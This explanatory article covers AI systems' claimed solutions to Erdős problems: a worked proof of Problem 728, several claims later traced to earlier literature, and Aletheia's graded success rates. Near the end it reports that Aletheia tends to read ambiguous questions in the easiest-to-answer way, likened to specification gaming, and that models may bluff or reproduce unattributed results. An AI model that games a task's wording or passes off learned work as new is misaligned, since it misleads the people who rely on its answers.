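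How strongly a null search suggests that a problem has no published solution depends on how often searches miss one. Suppose that 30 of 300 problems listed as open have a solution in print, and that a search finds two-thirds of those, the most favourable rate that fits the October record. The search would find 20 solutions, and 10 of the remaining 280 problems would still have one in print. That is about 3.6%, compared with 10% before the search. The proportion of 30 in 300 is only an illustration, but the calculation shows why a null search is worth posting even though it doesn't rule out a published solution. Running the same model again adds less than the first search did, since it is likely to miss the same papers.

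A positive search result is much easier to confirm than a null one, because a mathematician can read the paper and see whether it answers the question. When a search finds nothing, the solution may still be in a book that nobody has scanned, follow from a general theorem whose author never considered this case, or have never appeared in print. Feng and colleagues think it highly plausible that people had already discovered, at least implicitly, every AI-generated solution for which no source had turned up, but had not thought the results important enough to publish. A literature search cannot rule that out. Checking whether the solutions were already known, and whether they addressed the intended question, took the team longer than any other part of the project.

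More careful checks have also missed existing work. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians launched First Proof, a test of AI systems on research questions whose proofs they had not yet published. They first tried the questions on LLMs to make sure the answers were not in the training data. Soon after the launch, a partial proof for the question set by Fields medalist Martin Hairer turned up in an archived copy of his website, which he had forgotten to take into account.

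A literature search that finds no solution is also weak evidence that a problem is hard, because lesser-known problems may lack a published solution only because they have received little attention. An AI proof that follows such a search may well be new, but whether it is impressive depends on the argument and on how much earlier work it used.

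## Problem 728: a solution produced by AI, step by step

Ten days after their disappointment over Problem 333, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price had an AI-written argument for Problem 728, a question about factorials. This time nobody found an earlier solution. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes the problem as the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully resolved by an AI system working autonomously. The proof uses little more than prime numbers and school arithmetic, so readers can go through all of it and see which parts were already in print.

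### The question Erdős meant to ask

The factorial n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. If a + b = n, then a!b! always divides n!, because n!/(a!b!) counts the ways to choose a things out of n. But a!b! can also divide n! when a + b is a little larger than n. For example, 5!·3! divides 6! because both equal 720, even though 5 + 3 exceeds 6 by 2.

In 1968 Erdős proved that this excess is at most a constant multiple of log n. (All logarithms here are natural.) *Problem #729*, a copy of the website's entry for a companion question, points out that powers of 2 alone are enough to prove it. The number of times 2 divides n! equals n minus the number of 1s in the binary form of n, so it is always close to n. If a!b! divides n!, then n! has at least as many factors of 2 as a!b!. Since a!b! has roughly a + b of them and n! has only about n, a + b cannot be much larger than n.

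In the closing remarks of *On the Prime Factors of (2n choose n)*, Erdős, Graham and colleagues (1975) asked two questions about this limit, which became Problems 728 and 729. Problem 729 asks whether the limit is due only to small primes. For Problem 728, suppose that a and b are both larger than εn, for some fixed ε > 0, and that k = a + b − n is larger than c log n. The question is whether a!b! can divide n!k!. The extra factor k! makes divisibility easier because it supplies more prime factors.

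Taken literally, the question has a trivial answer. If a = n, then k = b, so n!k! and a!b! are equal, and b can be as large as we like. Erdős and his co-authors cannot have meant this. One way to rule it out is to require that a and b also stay below (1 − ε)n. With ε = 0.1, both must then lie between 10% and 90% of n. The question is then how large k can be.

The 1975 wording also leaves unclear whether c stands for some constant or for every constant. If some small constant were enough, a claim made a few lines earlier in the paper would nearly answer the question. Erdős and colleagues state there, without proof, that for a suitable c, the product of m! and the factorial of m + c log m (rounded down) divides (2m)! for almost all m. This is stronger than Problem 728 requires, since it doesn't use the extra factor k!. A new result would therefore have to cover large constants too.

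Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728*, a page in the company's collection of conjectures written in Lean, gives the version people settled on. The problem is to find, for every C > 0 and C′ > C, a, b and n with k between C log n and C′ log n. The upper limit on k excludes the trivial solutions once n is large, because if a = n, then b equals k, which is smaller than εn. According to the page, the website still displayed a simpler version with a trivial answer.

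The question was fifty years old, but Tao wrote in January that Erdős had misformulated it and that a version in the intended spirit, which GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle solved, had existed for only a few months. He thinks this helps to explain why no earlier paper had solved it.

### From 4 to 6 January 2026

On 4 January Barreto announced on the problem's discussion page that he had a Lean proof from Aristotle, based on an informal argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*, the informal argument contained minor errors, which Aristotle fixed automatically. But the website's statement of the problem was still vague, and Barreto's proof settled only one reading of it. After discussion, participants agreed on what Erdős had probably meant and classed the proof as a partial result, although Quanta Magazine dates the solution of Problem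 728 to 4 January.

The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be upgraded to the version the forum had identified. The answer was yes, and he gave the new argument to Aristotle, which produced a formal proof of the full statement on 6 January.

Some participants then believed that the second argument relied on a person's mathematical observation, which would have meant the result was not autonomous. Barreto explained that they had misunderstood and that he had given the model no such observation. Tao vouched for the result's autonomy, which Sothanaphan says helped settle the matter. In his own announcement, Tao was slightly more cautious, writing that AI had solved the problem "more or less autonomously", after some feedback on a first attempt.

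Without the forum's discussion, the work would probably have stopped at the partial result. People decided which statement was worth proving, which is part of the mathematics when a problem is misstated. But according to Barreto, they did not suggest any step of the proof.

A forum user called KoishiChan then searched for earlier solutions. After other claims of AI solutions, KoishiChan had often found older papers that settled the problems, but did not find one for Problem 728. Tao reported that people had found similar results with similar proofs, but not this result.

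Also on 6 January, Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle on its own proof to simplify it. Nat Sothanaphan, a software engineer and the most prolific participant in the site's forum, then worked with ChatGPT to turn the simplified Lean file into ordinary mathematical prose, and posted the result on 12 January. He wrote that ChatGPT had supplied a large fraction of the words and that he had checked everything as carefully as he would check his own journal submission. Several people used AI tools to produce readable versions around this time. The Decoder quotes Tao calling one version "still somewhat clunky and 'AI' in feel", although a few more rounds of revision brought the text close to the standard of a research paper.

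The published proof is Sothanaphan and ChatGPT's prose rewrite of a simplified version of Aristotle's Lean translation. It is a reliable record of what the AI tools proved, but a less reliable one of GPT-5.2 Pro's original argument, because Aristotle repaired and later simplified that argument.

### Turning factorials into carries

The theorem in Sothanaphan states that, for any constants 0 < C₁ < C₂ and any ε between 0 and 1/2, there are infinitely many triples a, b, n, with a and b between εn and (1 − ε)n, for which a!b! divides n!k! and k lies between C₁ log n and C₂ log n. The constants can be large and close together, so k can lie, for instance, between 1,000 log n and 1,001 log n for infinitely many n.

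The proof first replaces the three unknowns with two by setting n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, so that a + b − n equals k, as required. Since k is much smaller than m, both a and b are close to half of n, and the condition involving ε holds once n is large. It remains to show that (m + k)!m! divides (2m)!k!.

If we divide both products by m!·m!·k!, the requirement becomes that the binomial coefficient C(m + k, k) divides C(2m, m). Here C(r, s) = r!/(s!(r − s)!) is the number of ways to choose s things out of r.

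One whole number divides another if no prime appears more often in the factorization of the first than in that of the second. So for each prime p, the proof has to compare how many times p divides C(m + k, k) with how many times it divides C(2m, m). Ernst Kummer found in 1852 that p divides C(2m, m) exactly as many times as there are carries when m is added to itself in base p. Pomerance derives this rule in about a page in *Divisors of the Middle Binomial Coefficient* (2015).

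For C(m + k, k), an upper bound on the number of factors of p is enough. The coefficient equals (m + 1)(m + 2)…(m + k) divided by k!. Any block of k consecutive numbers contains at most one more multiple of p than the numbers from 1 to k do, and the same is true for multiples of p², p³ and so on. Each power of p that divides some number in the block therefore contributes at most one extra factor of p to the product, compared with k!. If p^J is the highest such power, p divides C(m + k, k) at most J times.

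The theorem therefore follows if, for every prime p, doubling m in base p produces at least J carries, where p^J is the highest power of p that divides any of the numbers m + 1, …, m + k.

The table applies the condition to two small cases with k = 2. It includes each prime that divides m + 1 or m + 2.

| m | Prime p | Highest power of p dividing m + 1 or m + 2 | Carries needed | m in base p | Carries when m is doubled |
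|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2² (divides 4) | 2 | 11 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 (divides 5) | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 (divides 6) | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 (divides 6) | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 (divides 5) | 1 | 4 | 1 |

For m = 3, there are enough carries for both primes, and C(5, 2) = 10 does divide C(6, 3) = 20. In the original terms, this is the case n = 6, a = 5 and b = 3, where 5!·3! = 720 divides 6!·2! = 1,440.

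For m = 4, divisibility fails because of the prime 3. In base 3 the number 4 is written 11, and 11 + 11 = 22 without any carry, so 3 does not divide C(8, 4) = 70. But 3 divides C(6, 2) = 15, so 15 cannot divide 70.

### Finding a number with enough carries

Primes larger than 2k never cause a failure, whatever m is. Suppose p is such a prime and p^J divides m + i, where i is at most k. Then m is i less than a multiple of p^J, so in base p its last digit is p − i and the J − 1 digits before it are p − 1. Since i is less than half of p, each of these J digits is more than half of p and produces a carry when doubled. For example, if k = 2, p = 7 and m = 47, then m + 2 = 49 = 7², so the condition requires two carries. The number 47 is written as 65 in base 7, and both digits produce a carry when doubled.

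That leaves the primes up to 2k, which are very small compared with m because k is only a constant multiple of log m. In such a small base, m has many digits, and usually about half of them produce a carry. A high power of a prime, however, rarely divides any number in a short block.

Suppose m is about 10¹⁰⁰ and k is about log m, or 230. There are 88 primes up to 460, the largest of which is 457. In base 2, m has about 333 digits, so doubling it typically produces about 166 carries, while the highest power of 2 dividing one of the next 230 numbers usually has an exponent of about 8 or 9. In base 457, m has only 38 digits and doubling it typically produces about 19 carries, but the condition rarely requires more than one.

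Some values of m might still have too few carries for one prime, so the proof has to find an m that works for all the small primes at once. It considers every m from some large number M to 2M. An m is bad for a given prime if it has too few large digits or if an unusually high power of the prime divides one of the k numbers after m. The proof shows that the bad values for all the small primes together cannot fill the whole range.

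The proof uses only the lowest 90% or so of m's digits to bound the number of m with too few large digits. As m runs from M to 2M, every combination of these low digits occurs almost equally often, so they behave like independent random digits. A large digit, meaning one that is at least p/2, always produces a carry. The chance of such a digit is 1/2 for p = 2, 1/3 for p = 3, and close to 1/2 for larger primes. Let μ be the expected number of large digits. By the Chernoff bound, the share of m with fewer than μ/2 large digits is at most e^(−μ/8), apart from a negligible error at the ends of the range. Since μ is at least about 0.3 log M / log(2k), e^(−μ/8) shrinks much faster than the number of small primes grows, and the total share of bad m over all these primes tends to zero.

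High prime powers are also rare. If k lies between p^j and p^(j+1), p^j normally divides some number in the block. The proof allows the exponent to exceed j by somewhat less than t, where t is 10 log log M, rounded up. For a given i, p^(j+t) divides m + i only if m leaves one particular remainder when divided by p^(j+t). The share of values of m for which this happens for at least one of the k possible values of i is therefore at most about p^(1−t), and the sum of these shares over all the small primes again tends to zero.

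When M is large enough, the bad choices do not fill the whole range, so some m satisfies the condition for every small prime. The large primes need no further work. With k equal to c log M, rounded down, for any c between C₁ and C₂, this m gives a solution of the required size, and repeating the argument with ever larger M gives infinitely many. The argument shows that m exists without identifying it. Its estimates are crude and take effect only when M is far larger than 10¹⁰⁰, which is enough for a statement about infinitely many n.

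Aristotle could take Kummer's rule from Lean's library. The file Sothanaphan describes contains its own version of the Chernoff bound, built from several smaller lemmas.

### How close the proof is to earlier work

Carl Pomerance of Dartmouth College had used nearly the same method in his 2015 article, where he proved that for any fixed k ≥ 1, the number m + k divides C(2m, m) for almost all m. "Almost all" here means that the share of numbers up to x for which the statement holds tends to 100% as x grows.

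His proof uses the argument about digits given above to show that primes of at least 2k never prevent divisibility. For smaller primes, he counts the m with unusually few large digits, then the m for which an unusually high prime power divides m + k, and finds that both are rare. He also remarks that the same proof works for the whole product (m + 1)(m + 2)…(m + k), even if k grows slowly with m. Since C(m + k, k) divides this product, that result already gives the divisibility needed for Problem 728 when k is fixed or grows slowly enough.

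Sothanaphan acknowledges the similarity and names two differences. The new proof lets k grow as fast as log m, and it works with C(m + k, k), which is the product (m + 1)⋯(m + k) divided by k!, whereas Pomerance's main result concerns the single factor m + k. Dividing by k! allows the constants C₁ and C₂ to be as large as one likes. The undivided product is a multiple of k!, which contains nearly k factors of 2, while C(2m, m) contains as many factors of 2 as m has 1s in binary, usually about half of its binary digits. For almost all m, the undivided product therefore cannot divide C(2m, m) once k is more than about 0.72 log m.

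So the main step beyond the 2015 article is the short argument that the exponent of any prime in C(m + k, k) is at most its highest exponent in any single number in the block. The step is useful, but a specialist would find it quickly. When forum participants asked Pomerance about the AI proof, he replied on 11 January that modifying his own argument and adding a lemma identical to this one should give a similar result. He wrote up the details in a five-page note dated 27 January, *Remarks on the Middle Binomial Coefficient* (Pomerance 2026), which proves that C(m + k, k) divides C(2m, m) for almost all m and every k up to e^(0.8√log m). For a number m of about 100 digits, this bound is roughly 187,000, compared with 230 for log m.

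Pomerance wrote his note after seeing that the question had an answer and roughly how the proof went, so his speed doesn't show that the AI solution was already in the literature. Nobody is known to have addressed Problem 728 explicitly before GPT-5.2 Pro. Still, the note shows that existing methods were strong enough to solve it, and that one of the people who knew them best could adapt them within a few weeks. Tao took a similar view in his announcement. He said the result demonstrated a genuine increase in the tools' capability and was also largely consistent with other recent cases in which AI had applied existing methods to Erdős problems.

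Pomerance's article may have been in GPT-5.2 Pro's training data, or the model may have arrived at the same method independently, since Kummer's rule is a natural starting point for studying C(2m, m). The proof doesn't show which happened. Either way, the model had to choose the substitution n = 2m, find a bound in which k! cancels, and combine the estimates for many primes at once. That is more than retrieving a theorem, and it resembles what a capable graduate student might do with a good reference.

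A related problem helps show how hard Problem 728 was. Ronald Graham offered $1,000 to anyone who could settle whether there are infinitely many n for which C(2n, n) shares no factor with 105, which is 3 × 5 × 7. Pomerance lists 1, 10 and 756 as examples. By Kummer's rule, doubling such an n must produce no carry in base 3, 5 or 7. Almost every large number has carries in all three bases, so choosing n at random doesn't help, and one must find numbers that avoid carries in all three at once. Bloom is among the mathematicians who have proved weaker versions of Graham's problem. Problem 728 instead needs numbers with many carries, which typical numbers have, so it was enough to show that a randomly chosen m almost always works.

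### Problems 729 and 401

AI tools then solved two related problems, Problem 729 on 10 January and Problem 401 on 11 January, again autonomously, according to Sothanaphan. *Problem #729* credits the solution of Problem 729 to Barreto and a forum user called Leeham, who used ChatGPT and Aristotle and modified the argument for Problem 728.

The same argument works because, for small primes, a typical m has far more carries than the proof for Problem 728 needs. A more general theorem in Sothanaphan gives a lower bound for this surplus. There are fixed positive constants c₁ and c₂ such that, for almost all m and every k up to e^(c₁√log m), each prime p up to 2k divides C(2m, m) at least c₂ log m/log p more times than it divides C(m + k, k). For larger primes there may be no surplus, but there is never a shortfall, which is all that Problem 728 requires.

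Problem 729, a companion question from 1975, asks whether small primes alone cause Erdős's limit. It drops the factor k! and asks whether a + b can exceed n + C log n, for any constant C, if one ignores primes below some bound that depends only on C. With the same n, a and b, the surplus must offset the missing k! at each remaining prime. A prime p divides k! at most k/(p − 1) times, which is at most c log m/(p − 1) when k is at most c log m. The surplus, c₂ log m/log p, exceeds this once p is large enough, because p − 1 grows faster than log p, and how large p must be depends on c but not on m. Primes above 2k do not divide k! at all. The answer to Problem 729 is therefore yes, and small primes alone cause the limit.

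Problem 401 is a more precise version of this question and also limits the shortfall at the small primes. The same numbers solve it. The shortfall may be as large as 2m, but in these examples it is only on the order of log m.

The website lists these as three solved problems, but mathematically they are close to one result with three applications. Problems 728 and 729 come from the same passage of the same paper. Counting each of the three as a separate AI success makes the January results look more varied than they were.

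### How large k can be

The theorem for Problem 728 allows k to be any constant multiple of log n, but Tao pointed out on the forum that its proof also works for k up to e^(c√log n), for some small constant c. Pomerance raised c to 0.8 in a note and remarked that any constant below √(log 2), about 0.833, would also work.

In another conversation with ChatGPT, Sothanaphan obtained the same constant. The original proof counted only digits that carry on their own when doubled. In base 3, for example, the digit 1 doubles to 2 and does not carry, but a carry from the digit to its right raises the total to 3, which does. Including these cases makes the expected share of carries one half in every base, up from one third in base 3.

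A rough argument suggests that √(log 2) is the true limit for typical m. If k is e^(c√log m) and p is a prime slightly larger than k, then m has about (√log m)/c digits in base p, so the chance that doubling m produces no carry is about 1 in 2^((√log m)/c). The number of such primes is nearly proportional to k. If c is greater than √(log 2), there are enough of them to outweigh the small chance for each, and one expects some prime to divide C(m + k, k) but not C(2m, m). The argument assumes that different bases behave independently, which nobody has proved. Pomerance showed only that if the divisibility holds for almost all m, k must grow more slowly than any fixed power of m, such as m^0.01. Problem 728 requires only infinitely many n, so exceptional numbers might allow a larger k than typical ones.

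## Other January claims and what became of them

Most of the other successes announced that winter fared worse than Problem 728, usually because someone found the result, or something very close to it, already in print. The proofs themselves mostly held up. Feng and colleagues write that every reduction in their count of new solutions came from clarifying the existing literature, not from mathematical errors.

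### Problem 333 and a theorem from 1977

Problem 333, the subject of Barreto's Christmas announcement, comes from the 1980 collection by Erdős and Graham. A set of whole numbers has density zero if its share of the numbers up to N shrinks towards zero as N grows, as it does for the primes. The question is whether, for every such set A, there is a thin set B such that every member of A is the sum of two members of B. "Thin" means that the number of members of B up to N is a vanishing fraction of √N.

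The answer is no, and a rough count shows why. There are about 10³⁴³² ways to pick a set A of 1,000 numbers below one million. If B has 100 members, a tenth of √N, they form at most 5,050 sums of two, and about 10¹⁰⁹⁰ sets of 1,000 numbers can be chosen from those sums. There are only about 10⁴⁴² possible sets B, so together they cover at most roughly 10¹⁵³² of the sets A, a negligible fraction. Nearly every A of this size therefore needs a larger B. The same holds for larger N, and one can combine examples from ever larger scales into an infinite set A of density zero for which no thin B exists.

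In 1977, three years before Erdős and Graham asked the question, Erdős and Donald Newman published a theorem that settles it. Feng and colleagues find this somewhat puzzling. The correction came quickly because the team already knew about the 1977 paper from Aletheia's run, and the forum user KoishiChan passed this on.

Aletheia's answer was close to a rediscovery. It went through the 1977 argument without mentioning Erdős and Newman, and gave the reference only in its last line. Without that line, the team would presumably have credited the model with finding the argument itself, at least until someone found the paper.

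### Problem 397 and the Chinese olympiad team

Problem 397 is about the central binomial coefficients C(2m, m), which also appear in the proof for Problem 728. The first four are 2, 6, 20 and 70. Erdős and Graham asked whether there are only finitely many ways to make a product of some of these numbers equal a product of others, using no coefficient more than once.

There are infinitely many. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 397*, a page in the company's collection of conjectures in Lean, credits the answer to Neel Somani, who used ChatGPT. For any a ≥ 2, let c = 8a² + 8a + 1. Then

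C(2a, a) · C(4a + 4, 2a + 2) · C(2c, c) = C(2a + 2, a + 1) · C(4a, 2a) · C(2c + 2, c + 1).

The identity takes some ingenuity to find, but school algebra is enough to verify it. In the smallest case, a = 2 and c = 49, so it becomes C(4, 2) · C(12, 6) · C(98, 49) = C(6, 3) · C(8, 4) · C(100, 50). Each central coefficient C(2m, m) is 4 − 2/m times the previous one, so C(100, 50) is 3.96 times C(98, 49). The product of the small coefficients on the left, 6 × 924 = 5,544, is also 3.96 times the product on the right, 20 × 70 = 1,400, so the two sides are equal. For general a, the ratio of the small products is 4 − 1/(2a + 1)², which equals the ratio of the large pair because c + 1 = 2(2a + 1)².

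Aletheia had produced the same identity in December, with the letters shifted by one. Feng and colleagues had not released it, and they conceded priority to the GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle solution. Priority soon mattered less, because somebody noticed that the problem was nearly the same as one that a contestant or coach had called "too easy" in an online discussion. That problem came from China's 2012 team selection for the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main contest for school pupils.

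Somebody had also asked about Problem 397 earlier on MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for mathematicians, and Noam Elkies had replied with a different construction. It is unclear whether his method gives infinitely many solutions, although Bloom believes it can. The Google DeepMind page mentions Elkies but not the olympiad problem, so someone who reads only that page would still think the AI answer was the first complete one. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, treats Problem 397 simply as the 2012 olympiad problem. Feng and colleagues use the more careful word "variant", but they agree that the old solution and the AI one are essentially the same.

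### Problem 281: what it asks

The claim about Problem 281 looked stronger, and it remains the most interesting of the revised claims. The problem belongs to the study of covering systems, which are collections of arithmetic progressions that together contain every integer. For example, every integer is even, a multiple of 3, one more than a multiple of 4, five more than a multiple of 6, or seven more than a multiple of 12. The moduli of this system are 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12.

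Erdős and Graham considered an infinite list of moduli n₁ < n₂ < n₃ < …. For each modulus, one chooses a remainder and crosses out every integer that leaves it. Suppose the surviving integers have density zero whatever remainders one chooses. Erdős and Graham asked whether, for every ε > 0, there must then be some k such that the integers surviving the first k moduli have density less than ε for every choice of remainders.

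If the moduli are the primes, the answer is easy. Crossing out one remainder for each of 2, 3 and 5 leaves 1/2 × 2/3 × 4/5 = 4/15 of the integers, regardless of the remainders. The primes up to 100 leave about 12%, and the share tends to zero as one adds more primes. For other lists the share depends on the remainders, which makes the problem hard. The assumption is about each infinite choice of remainders separately, but the conclusion requires a single k that works for all of them, and some choices might need far more moduli than others to bring the share below ε.

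### How the AI proof goes

Somani gave the problem to GPT-5.2 Pro in mid-January, and the model worked on it for about 41 minutes. Its proof is by contradiction and uses ergodic theory, the study of how often a moving point visits each part of a space over a long time.

If the answer is no, then for some ε and every k, some choice of the first k remainders leaves at least a share ε. Each modulus allows only finitely many remainders, so infinitely many of these choices start with the same first remainder. Among those, infinitely many also share the same second remainder. Continuing this way gives an infinite sequence of remainders that leaves at least a share ε after every finite number of steps.

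This does not yet contradict the assumption, because at least a share ε of the integers can survive any finite number of steps without any integer surviving all of them. For example, suppose we cross out the numbers that agree with 0 modulo 4, with 1 modulo 16, with −1 modulo 64, with 2 modulo 256, and so on through all the integers. The crossed-out shares add up to at most 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3, so at least two-thirds of the integers are left after any finite number of steps. Yet every integer is eventually crossed out, because the sequence 0, 1, −1, 2, … includes them all.

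The proof avoids this by shifting the remainders. A shift is an infinite list of numbers, one for each modulus, such that any finite part of the list comes from a single integer. Subtracting a shift from the chosen remainders gives another permitted choice. Averaged over all shifts, the share that survives every step is at least ε, even if the original choice leaves nothing. By Birkhoff's ergodic theorem, the survivors have a density equal to that average for almost every shift. Any such shift gives a choice of remainders for which the survivors have positive density, which contradicts the assumption. In the example with powers of 4, almost every shift leaves at least two-thirds of the integers.

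Tao was more impressed that the proof avoided errors than by its method. A proof like this can easily go wrong where it exchanges one limit for another, and he thought earlier LLMs would almost certainly have failed there. A reader gave the same question to the Chinese model DeepSeek, which produced a much shorter proof that took the tempting step of treating the density of the final survivors as the limit of the earlier densities. The reader then received an assessment from Anthropic's model Claude Opus that the two proofs were equivalent.

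### The older solution to Problem 281

Tao listed the Problem 281 result among the new solutions on his wiki and called it "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" so far, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. Problem 281 was clearly stated, unlike Problem 728, and the AI's approach came from a different branch of mathematics than the one people had been looking in.

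KoishiChan then found that two published results together already gave the answer. The first is C. A. Rogers's theorem from the 1960s that choosing the remainder 0 for every modulus in a finite list leaves the largest share of integers. With the moduli 2 and 4, for instance, crossing out the multiples of each leaves half the integers, because every multiple of 4 is even. Crossing out the even numbers and those one more than a multiple of 4 leaves only a quarter.

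Rogers's theorem means that only the case of zero remainders matters, where the survivors are the integers that no modulus divides. Harold Davenport and Erdős proved in a 1936 paper that if these survivors have density zero, the shares left by the first k moduli also tend to zero. So the step that fails for remainders in general is valid when they are all 0. A k large enough for zero remainders is then large enough for any remainders, because by Rogers's theorem no other choice leaves more.

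Erdős had therefore written half of the solution 44 years before he and Graham posed the problem. The other half, Rogers's theorem, was very hard to find. Tao could locate only three papers that cite it and no copy of the result online, which he thought might explain why AI tools did not know it.

Tao moved the result to the wiki's list of rediscoveries, but noted that the new proof was "rather different" from the published one. The published proof finds the worst choice of remainders and has to treat only that one. GPT-5.2 Pro's proof uses an averaging argument that applies to any choice, without identifying the worst. Tao judged the problem safely within reach of a competent specialist in combinatorial ergodic theory, and thought that the people who had looked at it mostly knew other methods.

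### Problems 205, 543 and 897, and a correction in February

Problem 205 asks whether every large enough number n can be written as a power of 2 plus a number m that has fewer than log log m prime factors, counting repeats. A typical number m has about log log m of them, so the problem requires an m with fewer than usual. GPT-5.2 Pro's argument shows that the answer is no. Barreto, who was partly responsible for the result and later co-authored Feng and colleagues' paper, stresses there that the argument closely follows earlier human work. It resembles a heuristic argument (one that makes an answer plausible without proving it) that Wouter van Doorn had posted on the problem's page.

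Less is on record about the other two, Problems 543 and 897. Problem 543 asks how many elements one must pick at random from a finite commutative group before every element of the group is probably a sum of some of those picked. Feng and colleagues count it as solved by AI for the first time, but do not discuss the proof. Problem 897 concerns functions for which f(ab) = f(a) + f(b) whenever a and b have no common factor. Feng and colleagues do not include it among the eight full solutions they accept as new.

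Van Doorn was also responsible for a correction to the team's own results. One part of Problem 935 concerns the product of three or more consecutive numbers n, n + 1, n + 2 and so on. The powerful part of that product is what remains after removing each prime that divides it only once, and the question is whether it can exceed any fixed multiple of n². Aletheia showed that it can. It started from pairs of consecutive numbers in which every prime factor appears at least twice, such as 8 and 9 or 288 and 289, and then chose the pair so that the square of a large prime divides the next number.

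After the team released its paper in late January, van Doorn pointed out that Problem 367 contains almost the same question. He had posted the same construction there on 20 November. On 5 February the team reclassified the result as a rediscovery, which reduced its count of apparently new results from five to four. *From Solvers to Research*, which appeared in July, still gives the count as five.

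| Problem | Tool | Date | First claim | Earlier work found | Latest standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 333 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 25 December 2025 | First problem solved by an LLM alone | Erdős and Newman, 1977 | Credit belongs to the 1977 paper |
| 397 | GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle | By 14 January 2026 | New solution | Chinese olympiad selection problem, 2012 | Rediscovery |
| 281 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Mid-January 2026 | New solution | Davenport and Erdős, 1936, with Rogers's theorem | New proof of a known result |
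| 205 | GPT-5.2 Pro | By 21 January 2026 | New solution | Heuristic argument by van Doorn | No earlier full solution found by February |
| 935, one part | Aletheia | Released in late January 2026 | New partial solution | Van Doorn's comment on Problem 367, November 2025 | Rediscovery |

Most of these corrections took hours or weeks and came from a few people who happened to know the literature or were willing to search it. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, from later in 2026, concludes that many AI solutions have proved less original than they appeared. Feng and colleagues write that human results are rarely redundant in this way, and attribute the difference partly to the simplicity of the AI solutions.

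### What one solved problem is evidence for

GPT-5.2 Pro's correct proof of Problem 281 shows that an LLM can handle a delicate exchange of limits at least once, and finding the 1936 paper did not change that.

The proof is much weaker evidence of how often the model would succeed. Even if we knew that somebody had tried a model on a problem only once and got a correct proof, the model's success rate on that problem could still be only 5%, since a model with that rate succeeds on its first attempt one time in twenty. We usually know even less, because failed attempts rarely become public.

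It is also difficult to tell whether a model learned the answer in training. Feng and colleagues could search Aletheia's logs for the pages it had opened during a run, but they could not check everything its underlying model had learned beforehand. They warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which an AI reproduces what it has learned without crediting the source.

The risk of copying varies considerably between problems. The olympiad problem behind 397 had been online since 2012, and two systems from different companies produced the same identity. They may both have learned it, or it may be the easiest one to find. For Problem 1089, Aletheia never mentioned the 1981 paper that contains the answer in its reasoning, but it mentioned the sequel many times, and the team considers this a very likely case of unconscious copying. For Problem 935, copying from van Doorn is very unlikely, because he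 posted his construction after the underlying model's training data ended and the logs show that Aletheia did not open the page. For Problem 281, GPT-5.2 Pro's proof differs from the published one, which is good evidence that it did not recite that solution, although it could have learned the averaging method from many textbooks.

### Which proofs were the "at least two"?

On 12 February, Scientific American wrote that an LLM had produced an original and valid proof in "at least two" cases. The natural candidates were the eight full solutions that Feng and colleagues listed as new and autonomous: Problems 205, 281, 401, 543, 652, 728, 729 and 1051. Some are stronger candidates than others. Feng and colleagues call the result on Problem 281 redundant with earlier literature, though they note in a footnote that the AI's proof is distinct. The solutions to Problems 401 and 729 use the argument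 for 728, so they add little to it as evidence of originality. The solution to Problem 652 follows immediately from published results.

That leaves 205, 543, 728 and 1051. The solution to 728 has the best-documented history of the four. In November 2026 Liu still said the problem had been open when the AI solved it, but described it as a minor question solved with known methods. Problem 1051, which Aletheia solved, is the only one that Feng and colleagues tentatively describe as slightly non-trivial and of some mild wider interest. The solution uses a classical technique, and they found earlier papers on closely related questions, but no human argument that seems to have inspired it directly.

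If "original" means that nobody had solved the problem before, Problems 728 and 1051 are the best-supported candidates, followed closely by 205. If it means that the argument is new, Problem 281 is a stronger candidate than 728, because its proof differs from the published one, while the proof for 728 is close to Pomerance's. Problem 1051 is a strong candidate under either definition.

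## Attempts whose failures were also counted

The solution to Problem 1051 came from a run between 2 and 9 December 2025, in which Google DeepMind gave its research agent Aletheia all 700 problems then listed as open on Bloom's site. Feng and colleagues published the results, including the failures. Because they started from a complete list, readers can calculate how often the system succeeded, which they cannot do from announcements of single solutions.

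### How Aletheia reached 212 answers

Aletheia has three parts, each of which calls a Gemini model. A generator writes a solution in ordinary mathematical prose, a verifier looks for mistakes, and a reviser reworks the draft. The cycle repeats until the verifier approves a solution or the attempts reach a preset limit. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) explain that a model can often recognise flaws in a finished proof that it missed while writing it. They suggest this may be because training encourages a model to guess or bluff, or because a long chain of reasoning makes a wrong conclusion look better supported than it is.

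The verifier approved answers to 212 of the 700 problems. Mathematicians on the team, most of them working outside their own fields, then reviewed these quickly and around 21 December had narrowed them to 27 candidates for the specialists. The team marked 12 of the 212 answers as ambiguous, for instance because the question was too open-ended, and graded the other 200.

| Grade | Answers | Share of 200 |
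|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but for a reading Erdős did not intend | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the question Erdős meant | 13 | 6.5% |

Of the 63 technically correct answers, about four-fifths did not address the intended question. The team had not given Aletheia the conventions on Bloom's site, and many of the misreadings occurred because it used a legitimate but different definition of a technical term. For example, the convolution of f and g can mean the sum of f(a)g(b) over all pairs with a + b = n, or over all pairs with ab = n.

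The prompts were therefore partly to blame. But Feng and colleagues also report in their companion paper that the model tends to interpret an ambiguous question in whichever way makes it easiest to answer, even if an expert would see at once that nobody meant it that way. They compare this to "specification gaming", in which an AI system satisfies the literal terms of a task in a way its designers did not intend.

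### Two success rates

Of the 200 gradable answers that Aletheia had approved, 13 (6.5%) settled the intended question. This rate measures how far a mathematician could trust an approved answer, and it means reading about 15 of them, on average, to find one that settled the question. Aletheia produced a correct and relevant answer for 1.9% of the 700 open problems in the whole run. Only four of the 13 answers appear to be new, which puts the rate of new mathematics at 0.6% of the list.

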